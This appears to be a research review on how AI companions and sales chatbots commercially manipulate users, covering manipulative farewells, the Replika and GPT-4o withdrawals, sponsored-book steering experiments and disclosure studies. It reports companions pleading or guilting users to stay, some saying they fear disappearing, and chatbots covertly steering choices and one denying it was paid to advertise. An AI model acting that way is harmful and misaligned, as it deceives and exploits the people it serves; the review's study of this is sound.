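User-written characters are another possible source of manipulative farewells. The researchers chose popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and on Character.AI users create the characters. A character may plead, or threaten suicide as one did, because a user wrote it as a jealous lover. But this can't explain why 31% of farewells on Replika were manipulative, since each user there has a single character based on the company's own design. Even on the other platforms, the company decides which characters to promote. If it ranks them by how much people chat with them, clinging characters can rise to the top even if no one at the company wrote them.

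Flourish's characters never pleaded with users to stay, which shows that a company can run a chatbot that lets people leave. This does not prove that the other companies chose the pleading, as is sometimes claimed, because Flourish may use a different model or give its characters a less romantic role.

The answer is therefore most likely mixed. People built the paywalls, the levels and the characters' place on the payment screen to sell. The pleading probably has several causes, and how much each contributes may differ between apps.

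### Evidence that would settle it

Much of the missing evidence is inside the companies. Each character's hidden instructions would show whether anyone had told it to discourage users from leaving. Training records would show what the company rewarded, such as longer conversations, daily visits, renewals or users' own ratings. Companies also often test two versions of a product on different groups of users. If a company tested a clingier character and kept it because more people stayed or subscribed, it would be difficult to call the behaviour an accident.

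A company could also run the farewell test at each stage of development, starting with the original language model and then adding the company's training, the character's instructions and the rest of the app in turn. If 5% of goodbyes got a pleading reply at the start and 40% did after training on engagement data, the training would be the main cause. The main cause would instead be a user's description of a possessive boyfriend if the jump came when the company added that description.

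Outsiders can do part of this work by comparing characters written by the company with those written by users on the same platform, or free accounts with paid ones. They could also check whether quarrels and romantic advances become more common just before a user runs out of free messages. An increase that disappeared once the user had paid would strongly suggest a link with sales. So far the audits have mostly used new accounts and short conversations, which can't reveal such a pattern.

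Complaints and internal messages would show what the company knew. Even if nobody planned for the characters to beg users to stay, a company can form an intent to mislead later. The farewell audit, published in 2025, named the apps. If a company has since read about the begging, measured what it gains from it and left it in place, it can no longer attribute the begging to the model alone.

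## How attached users react when the company's motive shows

A company gains little from an extra minute of conversation if it loses the customer. After their farewell experiments, the Harvard researchers tried to estimate that risk. In June 2025 they asked 1,137 American adults to imagine using a companion app from an invented company called Companiona. Each person read a short exchange in which a user wrote "I'm going to head off now" and the AI sent either a neutral reply or one of the five manipulative farewells from the earlier test. People rated their reactions on scales up to 100, including churn intent, their stated wish to leave the app. An asterisk marks a score that differed significantly from the score for the neutral reply.

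| The AI's reply | Churn intent | Would speak badly of the app | Company is liable | Company deserves to be sued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 45.6 | 35.5 | 58.0 | 16.6 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 73.8* | 67.3* | 76.0* | 37.4* |
| Says it needs the user | 70.0* | 62.1* | 75.7* | 31.0* |
| Demands an answer | 60.2* | 52.0* | 60.7 | 20.5 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 47.9 | 39.2 | 65.8* | 16.2 |
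| Hints at something the user will miss | 43.0 | 35.6 | 63.8 | 17.2 |

Restraint (grabbing the user's arm) and neediness did the most damage on every measure. The hook, "I want to say one more thing", had held people longest in the earlier experiment, and here the researchers detected no harm to the company from it, so a company that cared only about its own interests would drop restraint and keep the hook.

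The liability scores are harder to interpret. People gave the company 58 out of 100 even when the AI had only said goodbye, so the scores probably reflect a general belief that companies are responsible for their chatbots. Few people thought any of the replies justified a lawsuit.

Users seem to punish manipulation when it is both noticeable and unpleasant, so a pleasant tactic can go unpunished even if it works better. People rated all five replies, including the hook, as more manipulative than the neutral one, but they didn't mind the hook enough to want to leave, perhaps because it was polite. The comparison may also have made the hook seem less off-putting than it was. The neutral reply was "Okay. That's all for now", which replaced the warm goodbye of the earlier experiment and is curt enough to put some people off.

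Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a summary of a later version of the research, reports that people who perceive a manipulative intent are less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity. Friestad and Wright's "change of meaning" would predict that the promised "one more thing" becomes less interesting once it looks like a way to keep people on the app. The summary does not give the size of the effect.

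Nobody in the experiment had a history with Companiona or anything to lose by leaving it. An attached user might forgive more, because she would lose more by leaving, or feel more hurt, because she had trusted the character. Most of the evidence about such users comes from occasions when a company changed, restricted or withdrew a companion. A user may then grieve because she has lost a companion she loved, as she would if the company had gone bankrupt. She may also resent having been used to make money. These reactions are easy to confuse, but only the resentment is a response to the company's motive.

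### Replika in February 2023

Replika charged for erotic role-play, in which the character flirted and exchanged sexual messages with the user. Roughly half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their character. On 3 February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered the company, Luka, to stop processing Italians' data because of reports that children could reach sexual content. Luka had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. It strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play worldwide. Characters that had responded to advances the day before now replied, "let's change the subject".

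Many users didn't know why this had happened or how long it would last. Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, told Reuters the next month that the company had never promised adult content and had not meant users to become so involved. Artem Rodichev, Luka's former head of AI, told Reuters that the company had put more emphasis on such content after seeing that it helped sell subscriptions. Kuyda disputed this. On 24 March Luka let people who had joined before February go back to the earlier version of their character.

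De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit and compared those from before the change with those from after it.

| Reddit posts | 1 January to 2 February | 3 to 28 February |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts that mention a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |
| Posts with terms for mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |

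The share of negative posts rose by about 11 percentage points. It had fallen slightly over the same weeks of 2022, and it did not rise after an ordinary update in June 2023, so the removal very likely caused the change in mood on the forums. We can't infer from this how the typical customer felt, because upset people had more reason to post.

The researchers read 100 of the posts that a program had labelled as sad. Sixty-five actually expressed sadness, 60 connected it to changes in the user's Replika, and 40 said or implied that the Replika the user had known was gone. One user quoted in *Me and My Bot* (2026) was crying just after "a loving last conversation" with a Replika.

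The requests for refunds show a different reaction. People had lost something they had paid for, and some had paid in advance for a year or a lifetime. A customer can feel cheated by that without believing that the affection was ever a sales technique.

Other users did turn against the business. In *I tell him everything that I do*, Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues analysed 111 posts and 4,401 comments downloaded from the main Replika forum in May 2024, rewording what users wrote to protect their privacy. One user objected that Luka had lured people into romance with blurred messages behind a paywall, only for them to find that the company filtered anything beyond kissing and hugging. This user minded how Luka had sold the relationship as well as losing it.

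Users also suspected a commercial motive behind Luka's explanations. In a Reddit post about sexual images, Luka said that safety was its priority and that it had to follow the rules of Apple's and Google's app stores. Users answered that Luka cared about the safety of its business, and urged each other to "vote with their wallets". Some called themselves "test bunnies" because they felt Luka was trying out its updates on them. The suspicion was partly right, since Luka had mentioned the risk of losing its place in the stores. But a company that removes a popular paid feature to satisfy a regulator protects its income very differently from one that uses a character's affection to sell upgrades.

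Experiments help to separate grief from ordinary disappointment. De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine that various things they used or loved no longer existed. The users expected to be about as disappointed at losing a favourite app as at losing their Replika (75 out of 100 for both). But they expected to mourn the Replika (64) more than any app, car or brand (47 for a favourite brand), though less than a pet (75). The participants came from Replika's official forums, where Kuyda had helped to recruit them, so they were probably more devoted than most customers.

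Another of their experiments comes closer to showing how users react to an unwelcome truth about the product. They asked 302 users of companion apps to imagine one of three updates. Mourning averaged 14 when the update changed nothing about the companion and 21 when it improved the companion's understanding of language. In the third version, the companion could hold many more conversations at once, and was now talking to over 8,000 other people and deeply in love with over 600 of them. Mourning rose to 40, although people agreed that the companion had become technically more capable. No money was involved, but the users evidently cared whether the affection was meant for them, and a line such as "I exist solely for you" appeals to that wish.

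### Paywalls, limits and advertisements

A demand for payment shows the company's motive more directly than an update does. For *The fragility of AI companionship*, Zhang and Xie (2026) interviewed 25 people who had formed close relationships with chatbots, most of them with ChatGPT. Several disliked paywalls and emotional nudges to subscribe. One participant had exchanged only a few sentences with an "AI girlfriend" when it said it was strongly attracted to them and wanted to take the next step. The participant thought the app was "obviously" trying to create attachment quickly to sell a subscription.

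This is persuasion knowledge working as it should, but the user had only just downloaded the app, and a declaration of love is much easier to recognize as a sales pitch when it comes from a stranger. Zhang and Xie argue that such experiences leave people in lasting doubt about whether a companion is acting for them or for the company. Their interviews give good reason to think that this doubt exists, but their only quoted example of a sales tactic comes from someone who was not attached to the companion.

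An attached user can have the same suspicion and find it harder to act on. Chen and Hiniker describe people who felt baited by arguments that their companions seemed to manufacture. One woman's companion accused her of being unfaithful and repeatedly made her explain herself. Even if a user suspects that her companion is picking a fight to waste her time, she wants to clear her name if she loves it, so closing the app is harder for her than for someone who isn't attached.

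Complaints in app stores are mostly more practical. Rauh and colleagues quote reviewers who couldn't find out what a Replika subscription included, couldn't cancel one on Linky, or paid Nomi but didn't get the features. Customers could make the same kinds of complaint about a gym membership. In Baier's terms, these reviewers had relied on a seller that let them down.

The evidence on advertisements comes from general assistants. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) sorted app store reviews by topic and found that 73% of those about pricing and subscriptions were negative, as were 91% of those about advertisements. The reviews about advertisements mainly concerned Microsoft Copilot. The paper infers that people find advertising in an AI assistant "fundamentally inappropriate" because conversation depends on trust. That may be true, but people rarely praise advertisements in reviews.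 A comparison with reviews of advertisements in weather apps or games would show whether assistants are a special case.

Attached users write surprisingly little about being sold to. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analyzed the Reddit community of the same name and found worries about emotional manipulation by companies in 2.3% of posts. One member had noticed a sudden "push for sexual interactions that wasn't there before". *Technically Love* (2026) classified roughly 3,300 Reddit posts about romance with AI. About 26% concerned platform rules and changes, including censorship and new models. Subscriptions were only a small part of a separate category on technical problems.

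These figures could mean that users don't much mind the selling, or that they don't recognise it. Forums also lose the users who would be most useful to hear from, because someone who decides that her companion's affection was a sales technique may delete the app and stop posting. Those who remain discuss how to get around the latest filter.

### Retired models

The largest protests have been about models that companies withdrew. Many ChatGPT users had built their companions on GPT-4o, which OpenAI replaced with little warning when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. After an outcry, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

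*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found two main reasons why users in the #Keep4o campaign resisted the loss of GPT-4o. Some had built the model into their work, and others had formed a bond with it and felt grief and betrayal. Taking away users' choice of model turned both groups' complaints into a protest over fairness and autonomy.

Users in the campaign posted about OpenAI's conduct about as often as they posted about their experiences with GPT-4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,400 of the campaign's posts by theme. Of these, 15.3% dealt mainly with how OpenAI had responded and whether people could trust it, and another 14.9% described users' experiences with the model.

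Running an old model costs OpenAI money, but restoring GPT-4o only for subscribers also turned people's attachment into a reason to pay. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which is about teenagers who rely heavily on companions, describes the general problem that the company controls access and the user pays to keep a relationship they value. This would be true even if OpenAI had restricted GPT-4o only to save computing power.

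Some campaigners accuse OpenAI of putting its commercial interests first. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese report on the campaign, describes a proposal that a supporter called BlueBeba published that October. BlueBeba asked OpenAI to release the trained model so that others could run it, and complained that the company had retired GPT-4o as outdated yet considered it too valuable ever to release. His distrust of OpenAI's motives had not made him doubt GPT-4o, which he praised for understanding people in real time.

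Users' anger can be strong even when no sales motive is evident, as events in China showed. On 15 July 2026, at least two large platforms removed the humanlike characters that users had created. New national rules that took effect the same day forbid services to induce emotional dependence and ban virtual partners for minors. *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover vanished this summer"; 姜, 2026) describes the experience of Cheng Yu, who runs a hotpot restaurant in Shandong. She and her companion were discussing dinner, and he asked for her beef stew. When she told him to wait for her to come home, the app replied that it could not send the message because the character no longer existed.

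Cheng Yu did not protest, because she saw no point in fighting a big company. Others filed complaints or sued the platforms, even though the removal coincided with new rules and brought the companies no obvious gain. Anger at a company is therefore weak evidence that users have recognized a sales tactic. The Chinese users tended to avoid the word "love" in public. They said they were defending their digital intellectual property and had no emotional dependence on the characters. If people present grief as a property dispute, researchers can't tell the two apart by counting words such as "refund" and "heartbroken".

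### Whom users blame

Many attached users distrust the company but still trust the character. Lee and colleagues found the clearest examples in their research on people in relationships with ChatGPT and other general assistants. All but one of their 13 interviewees saw the platform as a channel through which their companion reached them. When GPT-5 made the companions colder, people generally blamed the company. Survey respondents said OpenAI had "lobotomized" or "censored" their companion, or would not let him speak. Some interviewees thought the new safety restrictions existed to protect the company from lawsuits.

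These users seldom ended the relationship. Many copied their records of past conversations and instructions for the character's personality to Claude, Grok, Gemini or another system, and continued it there. One woman reported that her companion still said the same things on Grok as on ChatGPT, "maybe a little less poetic". Another user accepted that his companion would be slightly different.

The companions often sided with the user. Several encouraged the move to another platform, and some said they were panicking or afraid of disappearing. In the forum posts Henriksen and colleagues studied, a Replika told its user that it wanted to be free and that someone was monitoring it. A language model can easily produce such lines when the user is already upset with the company, but they make the character look like a fellow victim even though the company's software is producing them.

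Many users trust the character and treat the firm as an intruder. This is almost the reverse of what Karen Jones's account of trust would support, because on that account people can trust a firm but presumably not a chatbot.

If a woman believes that OpenAI doesn't care about her but that her companion does, her distrust of OpenAI may not protect her from a commercial recommendation that the company delivers through her companion. An experiment could test this by telling attached users about a company's incentives and measuring whether they then follow their companion's advice less often. But loyalty to the character also makes it easier to leave the company, at least for users who can take the character with them.

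Not everyone divides the blame this clearly. Henriksen and colleagues found Replika users who were unsure whether either Luka or their Replika meant well. One felt a mixture of love, hatred and bitterness towards whatever Replika was or had become. Another felt that the company had exploited both her and her Replika, but she no longer felt as close to the Replika. *AI Gossip* (2025) also reports that users felt betrayed by both the company and their Replikas. The difference may arise because a Replika shares its name with the product and exists only there, while someone who has built a character in ChatGPT over many months has more reason to think of it as separate from OpenAI.

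Others blame the technology. A woman Chen and Hiniker interviewed complained that her companion turned every topic sexual, and she blamed the model behind him. This let her keep a good opinion of the companion himself. It also left open whether anyone at the company had wanted the model to behave that way.

Companies can also blame the user. A participant in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) said that when people reported problems with their AI on one app's forum, the lead developer would suggest that they must have said something the AI had picked up on, and the company deleted negative posts. This is one person's account of one app. But characters do adapt to what users write, so the suggestion is hard for a user to disprove. A user who accepts it has no reason to distrust the company.

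### Whether trust recovers

Luka eventually responded by letting users restore their old character. De Freitas and colleagues tested this remedy in a study of 320 users of companion apps. Those who imagined an update that made their companion cold and uninterested in them reported mourning that averaged 51 out of 100, or 39 if the company also offered to restore the original. The average was 8 among those who imagined an update that changed nothing, so the offer removed little more than a quarter of the added grief.

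Among people whose companion had not changed, mourning rose from 8 to 16 when the company said they could go back to the earlier version. The researchers suggest that the offer made them wonder whether there was a hidden difference.

But this was another imagined scenario, and it measured grief rather than trust. The Reddit data stop at the end of February 2023, more than three weeks before Luka made the real offer, so they can't show whether it worked. Through the end of February, the share of negative posts stayed above its earlier level on every day but one. Henriksen and colleagues drew on posts from 2023 and 2024, which include plenty of distrust. But half of the collection they sampled from consisted of the most popular posts of 2023, so their sample can't show whether feelings had improved by 2024. By then users had coined "post update blues" for the distress that follows a change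 in their Replika, which suggests that they had come to expect it.

Attachment to a product seems to recover more readily than trust in its maker. Supporters of GPT-4o were still campaigning in October 2026, 14 months after OpenAI first withdrew it. A month later, other users were calling the loss of GPT-5.6 "painful" and its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). GPT-5.6 belonged to the same series as the GPT-4o successors that some users had called "cold" and "soulless" (*Empathy Is Not What Changed*, 2026). The users who missed GPT-5.6 may not be the ones who disliked those earlier models, but OpenAI's treatment of GPT-4o evidently didn't stop users from growing fond of its later models.

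Subscription records would answer some of these questions. Luka could compare subscribers who had joined before February 2023 with similar subscribers from a year earlier, looking at how many in each group were still paying after three months, a year and two years. If the gap between the groups closed, the damage was probably temporary. Luka could also check whether people who accepted the offer to restore their character stayed longer than those who didn't, although the most devoted users would be most likely to accept.

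Users may stay without trusting the service, though. One Replika user had built copies of a companion on four other apps and found none of them as good, but still concluded that people could trust only an AI running on their own computer. In Zhang and Xie's interviews, a woman "downgraded" ChatGPT from romantic partner to friend after a technical failure. Both would count as retained customers if they kept their accounts. Teenagers and adults may also stay because they have no good alternative. A user in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* could have recreated a character on another service, but said that "it would not feel like the same companion". The records would therefore need to show whether people confided less, spent less or stopped following the character's suggestions, as well as whether they renewed.

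To isolate the effect of a commercial motive, a company would have to change how it sells while keeping the companion's character the same. It could randomly assign users to see the same subscription offer either in the middle of an intimate conversation or on a settings page, then follow both groups for a year. It could test the farewell hook the same way. If users who received the hook renewed as often as those who didn't, competition for customers would give the company no reason to stop using it.

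## Sales agents: do people notice the steering, and does disclosure protect them?

Customers expect a service agent to sell them something, so its motive should be easier to spot than a companion's. Researchers can also observe a whole shopping trip in ten minutes, then tell customers what the agent was trying to do and see who changes their mind. That is hard to arrange with a companion someone has used for several years.

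*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each person chose one free book from a catalogue of 5,495 well-rated Kindle titles. The software picked a fifth of the titles at random and treated them as sponsored, although no publisher had paid. Some people used an ordinary search engine that listed the sponsored titles first on each page. The others told a chatbot what they wanted, and it showed them five books at a time, one of them sponsored. The chatbot ran on one of five leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

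The chatbot came in four versions. The first showed the sponsored book first but left the books' descriptions as they were. The second was told to push people strongly towards the sponsored book without mentioning the sponsorship. The third pushed just as hard, but people had read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and the sponsored book carried a "Sponsored" label. The fourth was told to push so subtly that nobody would notice.

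After choosing a book, people could keep it or take $1 instead. They also said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books it favoured. The researchers then revealed which titles were sponsored and let everyone choose again between the book and the dollar.

| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection accuracy | Kept the book | Kept it after the truth came out |
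|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Persuading chatbot with warning and label | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Persuading chatbot told to avoid notice | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

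Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. People using a search engine that listed those books first picked them at close to that rate. With a chatbot that also put them first, the rate was only 4.4 percentage points higher than with the search engine, a difference that could be chance. The rate rose substantially only when the chatbot was instructed to persuade. That instruction worked about equally well with all five models, so a company would not need a special model to steer customers this way.

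The warning and label lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points, a drop that was not statistically significant. Telling the chatbot to hide its steering lowered the share by about 20 points, so a company that does this loses some sales. It would still sell sponsored books nearly twice as often as a search engine does, and fewer than one in six customers would notice any bias.

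### How the chatbots persuaded

Salvi and colleagues sorted the chatbots' tactics into eleven types and compared how often each appeared in descriptions of sponsored and unsponsored books. The persuading chatbot nearly always praised the sponsored book effusively, often tied it to the reader's own tastes, and wrote 67 more words about it than about the others. Outright false claims were rare.

The chatbot gushed about the sponsored book so often that the researchers could not tell whether it helped. The tactics most closely linked to a sale were attaching more caveats to the unsponsored books and describing them more flatly. The chatbot picked its tactics as it went along, so these links don't prove that the tactics caused the sales. But they suggest that the label did so little partly because it gave no sign that the other four books deserved better descriptions.

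An agent can also steer customers through the questions it asks, before it has described any product. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) reports a test with simulated shoppers, in which an AI shopping agent asked a question and a language model then chose a product based on the answer. Across 40 cases, the model chose the sponsored product 40% of the time after a neutral question and 70% of the time after a question aimed at that product's strengths. The sponsored product was the best choice in 16 of the cases. In the other 24, the model chose the wrong product 12 times after the aimed question. Similarly, a shop that wants to sell a light but fragile suitcase could have its agent ask how much weight matters to the customer and never ask how roughly she treats her luggage. Everything the agent said would be true, and a label on the suitcase would not reveal what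 it had failed to ask. Real shoppers might volunteer the missing information, so the figures show only that the method can work.

### What people noticed

Only 22.3% of the people who used the persuading chatbot noticed any bias. Those who did correctly named sponsored books as the ones it favoured 80% of the time. The detection accuracy of 17.9% combines these two figures, because anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Accuracy therefore seems low because few people suspect the steering, rather than because they can't identify it once they do.

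The figure for the labelled chatbot is harder to interpret. Six in ten people said they had noticed no bias, even though the researchers had warned them and the label was on the screen. Some may have missed the label. Others may have seen it and still not thought of the chatbot as biased. Salvi and colleagues favour the second explanation. If they are right, more than 35.1% of people knew about the sponsorship, but some did not use that knowledge when they read the recommendations.

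A shop could not detect the steering from its customer surveys either. People rated their experience with the persuading chatbot at 4.16 out of 5, the same as with the neutral one and higher than with search (3.85). People in all five groups were also about equally confident that the book would suit them. High satisfaction scores are therefore weak evidence that a service agent gives impartial advice.

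### When people found out

The second choice between the book and the dollar is the closest any of these experiments comes to a customer discovering the steering. In the group with the persuading chatbot, 152 of 404 people had kept their book. When they learned which books were sponsored, 26 switched to the dollar, and 5 people who had taken the dollar switched to the book. That left 131 people with the book, a net loss of 21, or about one in seven. The net loss was almost the same share in the groups with the other two persuading chatbots. Among people who had used search, it was 5 out of 133.

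Salvi and colleagues emphasise that most people stood by their choice. The hidden aim apparently didn't matter enough to those people to make them give up a book they liked. This is a problem for the view that undisclosed steering always misleads customers about something important.

But the loss of one in seven is probably an underestimate for people who had chosen a sponsored book, because it also counts those who had chosen an unsponsored one and so had no reason to change their minds. If people kept sponsored and unsponsored books equally often, about 93 of the 152 keepers had a sponsored one. If all the switching happened among them, the loss among them was between a fifth and a quarter.

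The stakes were also low. The chatbot suggested popular books that matched the request, and the sponsored one was chosen at random. Participants who discovered the steering had only been steered towards a good book that was free. A real sponsor may be paying because its product is more expensive or worse than its rivals, and customers who discovered they had been steered towards such a mattress or pension might react much more strongly.

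The drop was about 3 points even for the chatbot that only showed sponsored books first, and the difference from the 5-point drop for the persuading chatbots could be chance. So people may have reacted partly to learning that a chatbot favoured sponsors at all, whereas most shoppers already know that search engines do. This would fit Friestad and Wright's account of persuasion knowledge, since people have had decades to learn how search results make money and only a few years with chatbots.

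The labelled group also dropped by 5 points, although its members had known about the sponsorship from the start. Perhaps they learned only from the final explanation that the chatbot had been trying to steer them throughout the conversation. They may also have taken the dollar to show disapproval, because the researchers had just described the chatbot as manipulative.

### Advertisements inside the answer

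The sponsored books appeared as separate items that could be labelled, but an advertisement can also be part of the answer itself. For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that worked suitable brands into its replies. They asked 179 Americans to use either this chatbot or a version without advertisements for tasks such as planning meals and drafting a cover letter, and told them the study was about the chatbot's personality. For about a third of the participants, each reply with an advertisement had a small blue "Sponsored" link in the corner, modelled on search engine labels.

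About half of the people shown the label never noticed it, and only four clicked on it. Many noticed the brands but took them for ordinary suggestions. One participant saw Coursera and LinkedIn in the answers and assumed the chatbot had mentioned them because they were popular and trustworthy.

Among people using GPT-4o, the stronger of two models, the chatbot with unlabelled advertisements scored higher for credibility and helpfulness than the one without them. Some of these people mistook the links to advertised products for references. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) saw a similar habit when they watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy, but people felt no need to check them.

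In a cover letter for a teacher, the chatbot inserted an advertisement by writing that the teacher used the design website Canva to make classroom materials. Because the advertisement was part of the letter rather than displayed beside it, it made a claim about the teacher to an employer instead of only trying to sell Canva to the teacher.

People who became suspicious mostly asked the chatbot. Roughly 18 questioned it about the advertising or told it to stop, far more than clicked the link. Asking is natural in a conversation, but unreliable. When one participant asked whether the chatbot was being paid to advertise, it said no. A company that wanted to help suspicious customers could make its agent answer that question truthfully.

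When asked about advertising, many participants called it manipulative or intrusive, and some who noticed the label said they felt angry and tricked. The labelled GPT-4o chatbot also scored lower than the unlabelled one on every quality the survey measured, which gives companies a reason to make labels easy to miss. The results are only indicative, because each version of the chatbot had about 30 users and advertised nearly eight times per conversation. Most commercial services would probably advertise less often, which might make the advertisements even harder to spot.

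People dislike the idea in advance too. In a small survey from April 2025, reported in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), 31 of 48 people called advertisements in chatbot answers unacceptable and 2 called them acceptable. One person worried that "due to our trust in AI, we often fail to notice their existence". Half of Tang and colleagues' participants missed the label, which suggests that this worry was justified.

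The experiments don't show that companies are already steering people this way. As of May 2026, Qiu and Mei found no company that publicly documented selling advertising within the text of an answer, and the largest services kept their advertisements visibly separate. The experiments are a warning about what would happen if that separation disappeared. Researchers also know little about which labels would work in its place, according to *LLMAdBench* (2026), a set of tests on where to put advertisements in chatbot answers.

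### Friendly agents and upselling

A shop that gives its agent a warm manner may hope customers will spend more. Experiments have tested warmth and upselling, but mostly separately.

Warmth does not always please customers. According to Georgia Tech, some customer service chatbots in the three studies behind the paper *Bots with Feelings* used words such as "excited" and "delighted". This improved or damaged customers' opinion of the service depending on the kind of relationship they expected with the agent. Clark and Mills would probably have predicted this from their work on exchange and communal relationships, since someone who wants a refund may find delight out of place. However, customers who think well of the service do not necessarily spend more.

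In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, 2026), 407 people considered an invented situation they knew nothing about, and an AI assistant argued against an expert's recommendation. Some assistants were warmer than others, and some tailored their arguments to the person. People who trusted the assistant more were more likely to be persuaded by it and to rely on it, but neither warmth nor tailoring worked by raising trust. Even without tailoring, people were more inclined to follow the assistant than the expert. A friendly tone may therefore matter less to sales than critics of these agents assume, at least in a first conversation. It could matter more after months of good advice, when customers have a reason to trust the agent.

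A language model can upsell without much encouragement. Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as travel assistants, with instructions that mildly hinted that one airline was a sponsor. Most of the models recommended the sponsor's flight, although it cost roughly twice as much. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the test with twelve models and found that customers could largely prevent this by first asking for a neutral comparison table. The request cut the rate of sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% in ten open models and from 53.0% to zero in two OpenAI models.

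The table presumably works because it puts the two prices side by side, which makes the more expensive flight hard to recommend. It would help less with books or face creams, where differences in quality are hard to show in a table. Customers also have to think to ask for it, and people who suspect nothing probably won't. These tests involved no real customers, so they show what the models recommend, not what people would pay.

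An experiment combining the two would be easy to run. A shop could have its agent make the same upsell in either a warm or a neutral voice, assign customers to one at random, and compare how much they spent and how much they later returned. Returns matter because a warm agent might sell more simply by finding people things they like.

### Telling people that it is an AI

Lawmakers first turned to identity disclosure, which tells people that they are talking to an AI. There was once good evidence that it had a large effect. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) cites a 2019 study of sales chatbots by Luo and colleagues, which found that telling customers they were talking to a chatbot cut purchases by more than 79%. Customers who knew were more curt with the chatbot and thought it less empathetic. It is not clear that disclosure protected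 them, because a customer who refuses to deal with any machine misses good offers as well as bad ones.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared identity disclosure with intent disclosure, which tells people what the AI has been instructed to get them to think or do. The study tested political persuasion rather than sales. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it on behalf of a campaign. Participants rated their support for the policy on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

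The three groups used the same chatbot and differed only in the notices they saw. One group saw none. Another had to spend at least ten seconds on a card that said their conversation partner was an AI chatbot, not a person, and a banner repeated this throughout the chat. For the third group, the same card also said "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", named the position the chatbot would argue for, and quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order to keep quiet about its goal. Their banner repeated that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion.

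Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no notice and by 13.1 with the AI label, so the label made no useful difference. The intent disclosure halved the rise to 6.3 points, and this reduction appeared across all 60 policies.

The AI label failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98 or 99% correctly said they had done so, and almost 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. In 2019, by contrast, a customer on a sales call could easily have mistaken a chatbot for a person. Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which requires this kind of notice, began to apply two days after the experiment ended. A notice may still be useful where people can't tell whether they are talking to an AI, for instance on the phone.

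People who saw the intent disclosure argued back more in their heads, and 15.5% openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once, about twice the share in the other groups. They also rated it 5 points colder out of 100 and somewhat more manipulative. But they were not significantly angrier than people who had seen only the AI label, and anger stayed close to the bottom of the scale in all three groups. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen no notice, although the experiment required everyone to stay for two rounds, and in real life some would have left the chat.

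Half of the effect survived when people had read the instructions. This doesn't necessarily mean that disclosure failed, because the chatbot argued mainly with facts and evidence, and a good argument remains good when the person making it has an agenda. But some of what the chatbot presented as fact may have been false. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr mention earlier research in which the same style of instruction lowered the share of GPT-4o's claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%.

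### Why one disclosure worked and the other did not

The bookshop's warning barely reduced persuasion, while the political chatbot's halved it. Chance can explain only part of this difference. Without the warning, the persuading chatbot sold the sponsored book about 41 percentage points more often than random choice would have. Halving that effect would have meant a fall of about 20 points, but the warning's plausible effects ranged from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4. The warning could therefore have cut the chatbot's influence by a third, but almost certainly not by half. This comparison is also slightly less secure than the others in the book experiment, because the chatbots with and without the warning ran about three weeks apart with separately recruited groups.

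The content of the notices is a more likely explanation. People who read the political card learned which way the chatbot would push, how it would do so, and that it would not admit it. They could use that to interpret every message that followed. The "sponsored" label only described a book. The book buyers had also read that the chatbot would promote some products, so they knew part of its aim, but nobody showed them its instructions to make the sponsored book more attractive than the rest. In some conversations the chatbot even presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

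The subject may matter just as much. Most people already have some opinion on taxes or policing and know that campaigns are one-sided, so a warning gives them a reason to defend their view. Someone who wants a novel for the weekend has asked for advice and has no position to defend. She may read the label, decide that the book still sounds good, and choose it. Her choice would count as successful persuasion in the book experiment, but it isn't a mistake if she understood the sponsorship, since disclosure is meant to let customers make that kind of informed choice.

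The two experiments also used different measures. One used a 100-point scale, which can show that someone is half as convinced as she would have been. The other recorded which of five books people chose, which can miss a partial effect because a reader who has become less keen on the sponsored book may still like it best.

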